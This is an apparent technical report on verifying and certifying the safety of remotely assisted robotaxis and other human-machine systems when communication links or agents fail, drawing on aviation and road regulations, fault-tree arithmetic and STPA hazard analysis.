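# Verifying before certification that human-machine systems stay safe when communications or agents fail

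## What is being certified, and how links and agents fail

A human-machine system consists of people and machines that carry out a task together, along with the interfaces and links between them. Examples include an airliner with its crew and a driverless taxi with the remote operator who helps it past obstacles. Each person or machine that decides or acts is an agent. When a mistake in the task can kill someone, an authority often has to approve the system before it enters service, and the designers then need evidence that it stays safe when part of it stops working.

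Systems whose agents depend on one another can break down in two ways. In a communication failure, information between agents is lost, late, corrupted, misunderstood or left unanswered. In a capability failure, an agent can no longer do its assigned part, whether or not anyone notices. A well-designed system can often survive one or the other, but failures are harder to handle when the agent that should take over is also unable to act.

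*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that drives itself until it reaches roadworks its automation cannot handle. At the car's request, a remote operator guides it between the cones and hands control back at the far end. If the link degrades halfway through until the operator can no longer control the car, the automation may not be able to take over, because the roadworks lie outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. The paper calls the result an "undefined state", meaning that nobody has specified what the car does next. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

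Robotaxis already run into trouble at roadworks in ordinary service, so roadworks are a realistic place for one to need help. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after 13 such incidents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Another recall followed in November 2026, which Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes to trouble with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The problems were in the automation, and none of the three reports blames a broken link.

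### Advice or control

How much a lost link affects the car depends on what the remote operator was doing. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice while the automation keeps driving.

Most American driverless-vehicle companies say their remote staff only give the vehicles advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Waymo gave him similar accounts. But Tesla told him that its operators may, as a last resort, drive a car directly at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an operator prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 nobody had used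 it outside training.

The companies infer that losing the link is tolerable, since the automation was driving all along. Brettin and colleagues object that if the roadworks are inside the operational design domain, it is unclear why the car needed an operator. If they are outside it, the designers are relying on the automation for an emergency manoeuvre where, by their own definition, it was never meant to work. Waymo's account suggests a way out, since its cars also send requests when the automation could proceed confidently alone, and most of these requests resolve themselves before anyone replies. That seems right for many requests, but it does not help with a car that really is stuck, and an assessor can't tell the two cases apart from the claim that "the automation is always driving". Brettin and colleagues would permit remote operation only where the car can still carry out its fallback,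 meaning whatever the system does when a link or an agent fails.

### How communication fails

Total loss of the link is the simplest failure. A car's radio link depends on antennas and other people's network traffic, which the manufacturer does not control. Adding a second network makes loss less likely but does not rule it out. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, conclude that a safety concept must allow for losing the link.

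More often the link survives but slows down. Latency is the delay between an event at one end and its appearance at the other, and jitter is variation in that delay. The Law Commission (2023), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reports that jitter can harm driving more than latency itself, presumably because a driver can adapt to a constant delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives company averages of about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way, and a worst case of 500 from May Mobility. At 30 km/h a car covers about 2.5 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is a long way when steering between traffic cones. The same investigation cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no threshold for remote assistance. Transmission delay may matter less in remote assistance, since Waymo says the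 whole exchange, including the operator's thinking time, takes seconds.

The two directions of a link can also fail separately. Motional reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from car to operator but 80 from operator to car. If the video stops while commands still get through, a remote driver is steering without seeing the road. The commands can also stop while the video continues, leaving the operator watching a car that no longer responds.

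Stale data is more dangerous than missing data because it looks usable. An operator may see a clear lane and approve a path when a worker stepped into the lane a second ago. May Mobility says that its system blocks expired commands, but that check alone would not catch a new command based on old data. The companies rely on the car's own sensors to catch such commands. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that its vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Corrupted data raises a similar problem, since a damaged message may still look valid.

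A message can also arrive intact and on time but be wrong or misunderstood. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case to dispute the industry's assurance that cars ignore bad advice. The case shows that a car's onboard check of remote advice can fail, though not how often.

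Finally, the operator may be reachable but too busy to answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask an operator for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog whose delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software fault in the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can work when cars need help at different times, but in a city-wide power cut many need it at once.

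### How agents fail

Sometimes a machine signals that it has failed. A car, for example, may detect a fault or an unfamiliar scene, stop and send a request for help. In a silent failure, the machine gives no warning. For example, a sensor may miss an object, and the software keeps driving as if the object weren't there.

A car can also leave its operational design domain when nothing in it is broken. Brettin and colleagues distinguish a boundary that the system detects, so that it can hand over or start its fallback, from one that it crosses unnoticed. After an unnoticed crossing, the car may drive normally but no longer be able to stop safely, which nobody discovers until something else goes wrong. A car near a boundary might also cross it repeatedly. If the limit were a latency of 250 milliseconds, for example, an unsteady network could move the car in and out of its domain many times on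 one street.

Illness, drink or fatigue may incapacitate a human operator, and the Law Commission notes that moving displays can themselves cause drowsiness. A fire alarm in the control centre could remove every operator at once. A capable operator can also be overloaded, with more requests or more information on the screen than they can handle. In the San Francisco backlog, each car's message went unanswered because the people handling the messages had too much to do, so it counts as both a link failure and an agent failure.

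An operator who is alert and has enough time can also misjudge the situation. Remote driving weakens situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Depth is hard to judge on a flat screen, and the operator does not feel the car accelerate or the slight change in the steering that suggests ice. The Law Commission also worries about detachment, since an operator who cannot be hurt may have to resist the impression of playing a video game.

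From the other end of the link, many of these failures look the same.

| What the other end observes | Possible cause in the link | Possible cause in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The car gets no answer | Link lost, perhaps in one direction only | Operator incapacitated or overloaded |
| The operator's picture freezes | Video lost or badly delayed | Car's camera or computer has failed |
| The car gets guidance that does not fit the scene | Operator's picture was old, or the message was corrupted | Operator misjudged the scene |
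| The car does not follow guidance | Command lost on the way | Automation has failed, or is rightly rejecting the guidance |

Designers can use a single response to silence, whatever its cause. Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe if no reply comes "for whatever reason", which covers a dead link, a sick operator and a long queue. But a timer that detects only silence will miss a remote driver who falls asleep with a foot on the pedal, because prompt, valid commands keep arriving over a healthy link. A test that unplugs the link won't reveal this problem either. The causes of a failure can be hard to separate even afterwards. In the school-bus case, Senator Markey's office asks both whether the operator held a US driving licence and whether a slow link had supplied outdated information.

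### What counts as failing safely

Engineers describe the outcome of a failure with a family of terms that they have used inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, offer precise definitions. They start from the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f*, they set *o(f)* to 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, to 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped providing the function, and to −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available with the nominal performance, which is what designers expect of a fault-free system. The terms follow:

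- Operational: there is no fault, *o* = 1, and performance is at least nominal.
- Fail-operational: there is a fault, but *o* = 1 and performance is still at least nominal. A car that switches to an equally good second network would qualify.
- Fail-degraded: *o* = 1 but performance is below nominal, as when the operator guides the car more slowly over a poor link and the risk stays acceptable.
- Fail-safe: *o* = 0. The car gives up the trip and reaches a condition that really is safe.
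- Fail-unsafe: *o* = −1. The system cannot maintain a safe state.

Each label applies to a particular combination of faults, not to the system as a whole. Ten possible faults give 1,024 combinations, counting the one with no faults, and a single unhandled combination disproves the claim that "the system is fail-safe". Car makers often limit the work by assuming one fault at a time. This can be dangerous, as in the roadworks example, where an analyst who counts faults finds only the lost link and may credit the automation with taking over. The analyst doesn't count the automation's inability to cope with roadworks, because it is a design limit rather than a fault. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions presuppose that designers have already specified the system adequately and considered its technological limits.

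SAE J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automation brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the attempt to reach that condition. The remaining risk may be unacceptable, for example if the car has stopped across a live lane. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them, and the roadworks example suggests that they are right.

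The Law Commission describes several grades of fallback for the car. The crudest system brakes in a straight line, which on a left-hand bend could carry a British car over the centre line into oncoming traffic. A better system stops within its lane, though a following vehicle may hit it. An even better system finds a place to pull over, but it must perceive the road to do so, and several respondents to the Commission thought that this amounts to automated driving.

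Braking more gently gives the driver behind more time, but the car travels further with nobody in control and is more likely to hit something ahead or leave its lane. Brettin and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a lost connection also has no visible cause, such as a red light or a child in the road, to warn the driver behind of a sudden stop. Ordinary driver-assistance functions cannot take over. Lane-keeping and similar features need a human supervisor, who has just been disconnected, and automatic emergency braking is designed to soften imminent collisions, not to drive the car.

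### Checking, and what the checks cover

Three activities help determine whether such a car should enter service. Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. If the designers require the car to begin its fallback within half a second of the last valid command, engineers can cut the link many times and measure the delay. Validation checks that the system, with its real users, does what is needed in its real setting. The car might meet the half-second requirement every time but fail validation because it stops beside an open trench, or stops so often that operators learn to work around it. Companies do not always use the words this way. In its reply to the senator, Waymo says it validates that the system "performs as designed" in every software release, which this report would call verification.

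Certification is an authority's formal finding, before a system enters service, that it meets the applicable safety rules. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A car could satisfy every applicable rule and still have no defined behaviour at roadworks if no rule covers them. The rules and the supporting evidence therefore limit what can be inferred from a certificate.

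That evidence can come from analysis, proof, simulation, experiment or service, and in every case it matters which failures, situations and people it covers. For example, engineers might cut the link to a car on an empty, straight test track while a rested colleague watches the screen. This trial covers total loss of the link, but not jitter or a stale picture, and it doesn't include a bend, workers or a van behind the car. The colleague also may not represent the people who will do the job. May Mobility's operators work shifts of under eight hours with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora assigns its staff to 12-hour shifts, by day or by night.

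## What regulators ask designers to show

The designer of the roadworks car has to know what the authority will accept. Some rules limit how often a dangerous failure may happen. Others require proof that trained people can do their job with the equipment, including when something goes wrong. Regulators can also specify what the machine must do once a link or an agent has failed. Airliner rules rely mostly on the first two kinds of requirement, while rules for remotely controlled vehicles rely more on prescribed fallbacks.

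### Probability targets

The US rule on aircraft system safety, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires manufacturers of transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners, to show that the worse the effect of a failure, the less often the failure will happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended the rule in August 2024 with *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The European counterpart is CS 25.1309, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA adopted the changes that a harmonisation working group had recommended in October 2003, according to an excerpt of the US rule reproduced by NIST, the US standards institute.

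The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out one way to comply with the agency's rules. It classifies failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aeroplane and the people in it. There is no limit on the probability of a failure condition that has no effect on safety.

| Class | Effect on aeroplane and occupants | Effect on flight crew | Average probability per flight hour |
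|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | Too distressed or overworked to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

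Test flights cannot cover a billion hours, which would take a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, more than 300 years. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability of system failure from the failure rates of parts. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation is wrong if one event, such as a fire or a shared software error, can disable both channels, so the analysis has to look for such common-cause failures. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, with narrow exceptions such as failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen.

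The manufacturer must eliminate significant silent failures as far as is practical and shorten the time for which the rest can go unnoticed. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by that time at or below 1/1,000. A backup that fails silently once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. A remote driving company could apply the same calculation to a standby network it rarely uses.

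The circular is voluntary, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The FAA treats meeting the numbers as some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient". Engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so the manufacturer may rely on "development assurance", a disciplined way of setting and checking requirements that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. Even for machines, part of the safety claim therefore rests on how the engineers worked rather than on a measured rate.

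The FAA does not ask for a rate of crew error, and says that quantifying such error is "not currently considered feasible". Where safety depends on the crew responding to a failure, the manufacturer must instead verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists make this judgement, using simulator or flight tests in complex cases. They must also consider what happens if the crew acts wrongly or not at all. But if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the required action.

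Assuming that the crew will respond correctly is generous. Suppose a combination of faults arises once in 100,000 flight hours and causes a catastrophe unless the crew responds correctly. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the crew could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Hardly anyone has data that could support such a figure for a rare emergency, and the analysis does not require it. After the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, which the FAA did in its 2024 circular. Better records make the assumption easier to challenge, but they do not establish how often crews fail.

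The same limit applies to pilot incapacitation, which the severity table includes only as an effect of an aircraft failure, such as a loss of cabin pressure. A pilot's heart attack is not an equipment failure, so the calculation does not include it.

### Demonstrated human performance

Another airliner rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires the manufacturer to show that qualified crew members, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks that go with its intended functions. Controls and information must be clear, and usable as quickly as the task demands. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage mistakes that can reasonably be expected in service. This last requirement does not cover errors of manual flying skill, malice, recklessness or acts under duress.

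The FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)* lists separate guidance for this rule and for the rule on minimum crew. A manufacturer can argue from similarity to an approved design, analyse the tasks, watch pilots use a mock-up or simulator, or test in flight. The manufacturer proposes a method for each feature and seeks the authority's agreement. This rule sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of pilots or pass mark.

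A successful demonstration with a few crews cannot show that failures are rare. If 20 crews face the same emergency and all of them cope, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 crews without a single failure. Such trials are good, however, at finding faults in the design. If three crews out of 20 misread the same warning, the designers have found a problem that they could not have calculated from component failure rates, and they can change the warning.

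The rule on minimum crew, 14 CFR 25.1523, requires enough crew for safe operation. The FAA considers their workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. Appendix D to the same regulations lists the criteria for this assessment, which are six basic functions, including navigation, communication and command decisions, and ten workload factors. One factor is the chance that one emergency leads to others. Another is the incapacitation of a crew member, but only where an operating rule already requires at least two pilots.

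That condition matters for proposals to remove a pilot because, read literally, Appendix D does not cover incapacitation when the operating rules allow a crew of one, which is when it would be most dangerous. For now, the operating rules still require two pilots on many commercial flights. In Europe, as EASA explains, these flights need two pilots at the controls in every turbojet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want to let one of them rest during the cruise. EASA's rule-making on this proposal aims for safety at least equal to that of today's crews and lists coping with incapacitation among the necessary measures. The two-pilot rule provides a second person who can usually take over, because both pilots sit in the same cockpit and need no radio link to each other. Applying the rule requires no estimate of how often pilots become incapacitated.

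Remote operation loses that advantage, and 25.1302 covers only equipment that the crew use from their normal seats on the flight deck, so it does not cover a control room on the ground. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025), the FAA tries to consider such systems as a whole. The framework covers all aircraft, including drones and remotely piloted air taxis. Under its principles, the applicant's description of the aircraft should include ground stations and outside service providers, and one "system integrator" must take responsibility for everything. The applicant must also design for the pilot behaviour that it expects. The FAA calls the document an "initial step", and its principles are meant to guide future work and create no new test that an applicant can pass or fail.

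The framework classifies automation separately for each task. Assistive automation helps a pilot who is doing the task. Supervised automation can do the task but needs a pilot to watch it. "Alternative" automation needs no watching while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot takes over when it cannot. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task, so it must behave appropriately in every condition. A robotaxi that calls for help at roadworks resembles alternative automation. The definition of that category does not cover the case where the automation needs the pilot to take over and nobody can reach the pilot.

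The FAA acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance. It also lists as a challenge that pilots have traditionally dealt with situations nobody anticipated, which becomes difficult or impossible once their tasks are autonomous. Its remedies are simpler designs, suitable information and controls for the pilot, and monitoring in service. These are sensible, but monitoring produces evidence only after approval.

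### Prescribed fallbacks

Regulators who prescribe a fallback assume that the failure will happen, so the designer does not need to know how often it will happen or why. This helps when the car cannot distinguish a lost connection from a sick remote operator.

Germany's regulation on remote driving came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's article *Germany*. It allows speeds of up to 80 km/h. The regulation, published in the federal law gazette as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), provides an exemption from ordinary traffic law for remotely steered vehicles. It uses the term *Fahrtverzug* for the distance a vehicle covers without the remote driver's control because of latency. At 80 km/h, a delay of 300 milliseconds makes that distance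 nearly 7 metres.

The vehicle's keeper, who need not be its manufacturer, must apply to the Federal Motor Transport Authority with a functional safety concept, a cybersecurity concept, and proof that the underlying vehicle already has ordinary approval and still meets the normal rules. The authority must check the application before granting a licence and can bring in a recognised expert. If the keeper later changes the system, the vehicle must stay off public roads until the authority agrees to the change.

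According to Bird & Bird, the vehicle must automatically enter a minimal risk condition if the radio connection fails. The regulation defines this condition as a standstill with hazard lights on, in the safest possible place, with due regard to traffic and the greatest possible safety for everyone involved. To reach this condition, the vehicle needs a system for minimal risk manoeuvres that is separate from automatic emergency braking. But Brettin and colleagues point out that the regulation does not specify what this system must be able to do.

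Much then depends on how "possible" is interpreted. The keeper of a car that can only brake could argue that its own lane was the safest place possible. The authority could examine the safety concept and reject that argument, but two examiners might reasonably disagree. SAE J3016 does little to resolve this. Brettin and colleagues explain that it gives stopping in lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition and leaves out of scope.

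The authority responsible under state law must give a second approval, for where the vehicle may drive. The area must be suitable, and the keeper must have enough qualified remote drivers. When judging suitability, the authority disregards defects that become apparent only through force majeure or in exceptional circumstances. A city-wide power cut might well count as exceptional, so the assessment of the area could exclude the kind of event that overwhelmed Waymo's operators in San Francisco, even though links and people are most likely to fail together during such an event.

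The regulation also requires remote drivers to be at least 21, to have held the right licence for three years and to meet the fitness standards for carrying passengers. They must attend training by the keeper on subjects including the causes and effects of latency, possible video faults and situation awareness. This training gives them some preparation for a bad link, but the regulation does not require a demonstration that such drivers can do the task with this equipment, as 25.1302 does for airliner cockpits.

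Some evidence comes only after approval. The vehicle's keeper must commission scientifically independent research into the effects on traffic safety and on the remote drivers, and into whether the regulation's requirements make sense. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. This is reasonable for a trial, though it means that part of the evidence comes from driving on public roads. The law behind the trial requires the regulation to prevent risks to road safety, and Bird & Bird question whether remote driving meets that condition.

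In Britain, the Law Commission took a different approach in its 2023 recommendations, which are not law. It proposed that companies should need special permission to drive a vehicle remotely when nobody inside can take over. To get permission, they would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As Brettin and colleagues summarise the advice, the safety case should address what the vehicle does when the connection fails, and it is up to the developer to show that this is safe enough in its context. The Commission would thus leave the choice of device open, whereas Germany names a device without stating its performance. The British approach suits unusual vehicles better, but it needs an examiner who can spot a weak argument.

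BSI Flex 1886, a voluntary British guide, covers the technical side of remote operation. It does not resolve how far a safety argument may depend on the communications link, and Brettin and colleagues cite it as evidence that this is still a research question.

### Fallbacks in the air

An aircraft that loses its link cannot stop in midair. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flying, deals with this in Volume VI of Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. The volume's standards for remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply to international flights from late November 2026. ICAO addresses them to states, which put them into national law and can notify ICAO where their own rules differ.

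ICAO combines a performance target for the link with a fallback. The link has to meet requirements for delay, availability, continuity and integrity that suit the operation. If performance drops too low for the pilot to manage the flight safely, the link counts as lost after a set "decision time". The aircraft then follows a procedure planned in advance, which air traffic controllers need to know. The waiting period should stop an unsteady signal from switching the aircraft in and out of its fallback, the problem that a latency limit could cause for a car. Operators and national authorities have to choose a period that suits the airspace, because a long wait leaves the aircraft without effective control and a short one sends it off its expected route for a brief dropout.

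Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a human operator has selected. Under the January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, such a weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator has not already chosen, even if communications degrade or fail. The directive is internal policy, so the department's programmes must prove compliance to its own reviewers through verification and realistic testing.

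This clause is easier to check than an instruction to reach a safe place, because testers can jam the link and see whether the weapon picks a new target. But it doesn't specify whether the platform should fly home, circle or land. It also allows the weapon to carry on against a target that a human chose before the link failed, though that choice may be out of date. For example, a bus may have pulled up beside the target since then, and the operator can no longer call off the attack.

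The main US rule for civilian drones is still unfinished. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposed a new Part 108 for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, for example on deliveries or surveys. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that White House reviewers had held the final version since 10 July 2026 and still had it on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline.

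The law firm Pillsbury writes that the proposal would require operators to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for lost links. Manufacturers would test their drones against consensus standards, according to an FAA fact sheet. Industry bodies usually write such standards, so they would set much of the detail of what counts as adequate. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports that industry groups and operators object to a "prohibition on manual pilot control". The objection has some merit, since a person who can give only high-level commands may be unable to help when the automation fails but the link still works. But the ban would also stop operators from relying on manual rescue, which is impossible when the link is lost.

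The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. A drone could not receive such an aircraft's position, so the aircraft's pilot would have to avoid a collision with something that may be too small to see easily. Ryan notes exceptions around airports, in busier airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. A later report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance.

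### What each kind of requirement misses

None of the aviation rules applies to the car at the roadworks, but their logic does.

| Requirement | What the designer would show | How the car could still hurt someone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability target | Losing the link and then hitting a worker is rarer than the limit | Both networks use one mast, or the analysis credits an operator who is too busy |
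| Demonstrated human performance | Trained operators guide the car through, with realistic screens and delays | The link drops and no operator, however good, can act |
| Prescribed fallback | The car stops by itself when the link is lost | It stops in front of a lorry |

The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. The same reasoning seems to apply to a remote operator who may be ill, overloaded or mistaken. A made-up failure rate for the operator would make the analysis look more precise than it is, and leaving the operator out of the analysis would be worse.

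But a prescribed response can still be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues simulated urban traffic and found high collision rates when a car braked hard to a standstill after losing its link. They require that the car always be able to carry out its fallback, so that the safety argument would not depend on a reliable connection. That is an improvement, though the link's reliability would still matter.

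If a car must make an emergency stop whenever it loses its communications link, the number of lost links determines the number of stops. Suppose a car loses its link once every 500 hours, and one stop in 1,000 ends in a serious collision. That makes one such collision every 500,000 hours, and halving the number of lost links would halve the number of collisions. A regulator who prescribes a fallback therefore still needs to know how often the car will use it and how often using it causes harm.

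A fallback also has to start when it is needed. One that starts only when commands stop arriving would not respond to an unconscious remote driver whose commands keep coming. The FAA's circular is stricter about detection than a requirement simply to stop. Where safety depends on a warning, the manufacturer must verify that the sensors and logic always detect the situation, across its various causes, phases of flight and environments. An equivalent requirement for remote driving would have the company show that the car or the control centre detects an unconscious driver as reliably as a broken link.

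## Hazard analysis and its assumptions about people

Hazard analysis is the organised search for ways a system could cause harm. It gives engineers a list of dangerous situations and their possible causes, which they use to write requirements and plan tests. For example, someone has to think of a remote driver falling unconscious before a company can show that its system detects it. Analysts also have to make assumptions about what people will do when things go wrong. A wrong assumption of this kind went uncorrected throughout the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

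### Working from functions and failures

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on how Boeing analysed the 737 MAX, describes three methods that aircraft makers use. In a functional hazard assessment, analysts identify the ways a function could fail and classify each by severity. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each possible failure and work out its effects. In a fault tree analysis, they work back from one bad outcome to the events that could cause it.

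At the roadworks, one function is guiding the car between the cones. If guidance stops, the result is a delay if the car can halt safely, but may be a worker's death if it can't. The analyst has to assign a severity to this failure, often before anyone has tested the fallback. In aviation, the severity determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training will be, so designers have to prove less about the fallback when the analyst is optimistic about it.

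A fault tree connects events with two kinds of gate. Under an OR gate, any one of the events is enough to cause the event above, so the rates of rare events add up. Under an AND gate, all of them must happen, so their probabilities multiply, provided they are independent. The top event of the roadworks tree might be "the car loses its link and fails to stop safely", with an AND gate below it joining a lost link and a failed fallback. An antenna fault or a network outage could break the link. If each happens once in 2,000 hours, the link fails once in 1,000 hours. If the fallback fails once in every 1,000 times the car needs it, the two fail together once in a million hours.

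### When one event disables both

The figure of one in a million is wrong if the link and the fallback can fail for the same reason. A collision might smash the antenna and the cameras. A computer fault might stop both the radio and the software that brings the car to a halt. Suppose that 5% of link losses have a cause that also disables the fallback. Let *λ* be the rate at which the link fails, *β* the share of those failures with a common cause, and *p* the chance that the fallback fails by itself. The rate of joint failure is then

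*λ* × [*β* + (1 − *β*) × *p*] = 0.001 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001] ≈ 0.000051 per hour,

or about once in 20,000 hours. That is roughly 50 times the rate calculated on the assumption of independence. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, it is the difference between one joint failure a month and three every two days.

The formula also implies that the designers should focus on reducing common causes. Halving the share of common causes would nearly halve the joint failure rate, whereas making the fallback ten times more reliable would reduce the rate by less than 2%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared cause.

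*β* is hard to measure. A company that had recorded 59 link losses, with the fallback working every time, could say with 95% confidence only that the share was below 5%. It would need about 3,000 such losses to show that the share was below 0.1%, the point at which shared causes stop dominating in this example. The losses would also have to happen in service, because unplugging the link on a test track leaves out collisions, computer faults and anything else that might disable the fallback along with the link.

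One remedy for shared causes is to build the backup differently from the main system. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) refers manufacturers to a position paper on when to use such dissimilar designs in flight-critical systems. The equivalent for a car might be a second network with its own masts and power supply.

Dissimilar equipment does not remove dependence that comes from the situation. The car requests guidance at roadworks because its automation performs poorly there, so a link loss during guidance tends to happen where the fallback is weakest. Suppose the fallback fails once in 1,000 times on ordinary roads but once in ten at roadworks. An analyst who uses the rate from general driving would then underestimate the joint failure rate during guidance by a factor of 100, even though no single event has disabled both parts.

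### Working from control

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, deals better with accidents in which no part breaks. Analysts who use it treat safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. If that model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even when it is working correctly.

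*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes the steps of STPA. Analysts first define the accidents and hazards they want to prevent and draw the control structure. They then look for unsafe control actions, and finally work out how each could arise by examining the controllers' process models and every path in the control structure.

For remote assistance at the roadworks, the main loop is:

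operator → link → automation → steering and brakes → car among the cones → cameras → link → operator.

*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes two delays in the remote operator's control loop: glass latency, on the way to the operator's screen, and actuator latency, on the way to the car's controls. The onboard automation has a shorter loop, from the car's sensors to its brakes. In the paper's design, the operator and the automation both control the car, but the automation's commands take priority. An analyst therefore has to consider what happens when the two disagree, including when the automation overrules an operator who is right.

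*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to provide it when it is needed, provide it when it is dangerous, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The table applies these four ways to the roadworks.

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Possible cause |
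|---|---|---|
| Operator tells the car to stop | Missing: a worker steps into the path and the operator sends nothing | Missing message: the video has frozen and nothing on the screen reveals it |
| Operator approves a path | Wrong: the path leads into a lane that workers have just closed | Wrong belief: the operator is looking at an old picture |
| Automation starts the fallback | Too late: the car is already in the narrowest stretch | Missing message: guidance has stopped, and the car waits too long before reacting |
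| Automation starts the fallback | Too early: the car brakes hard for a brief dropout, with a van close behind | Wrong belief: the automation treats a short delay as a lost link |
| Operator guides the car through | Stopped too soon: guidance ends halfway | Lost capability: the operator has collapsed and the automation cannot interpret the cones |

Each row should lead to a testable requirement. For example, if a worker standing two metres to the side of the approved path starts walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, they will reach it in 1.3 seconds. To protect this worker, the operator's picture would have to be less than 1.3 seconds old when the car acts on the approval. But Waymo says a remote assistance exchange takes seconds, so under any realistic limit on the picture's age, the operator can choose the route without being able to guarantee that it is clear.

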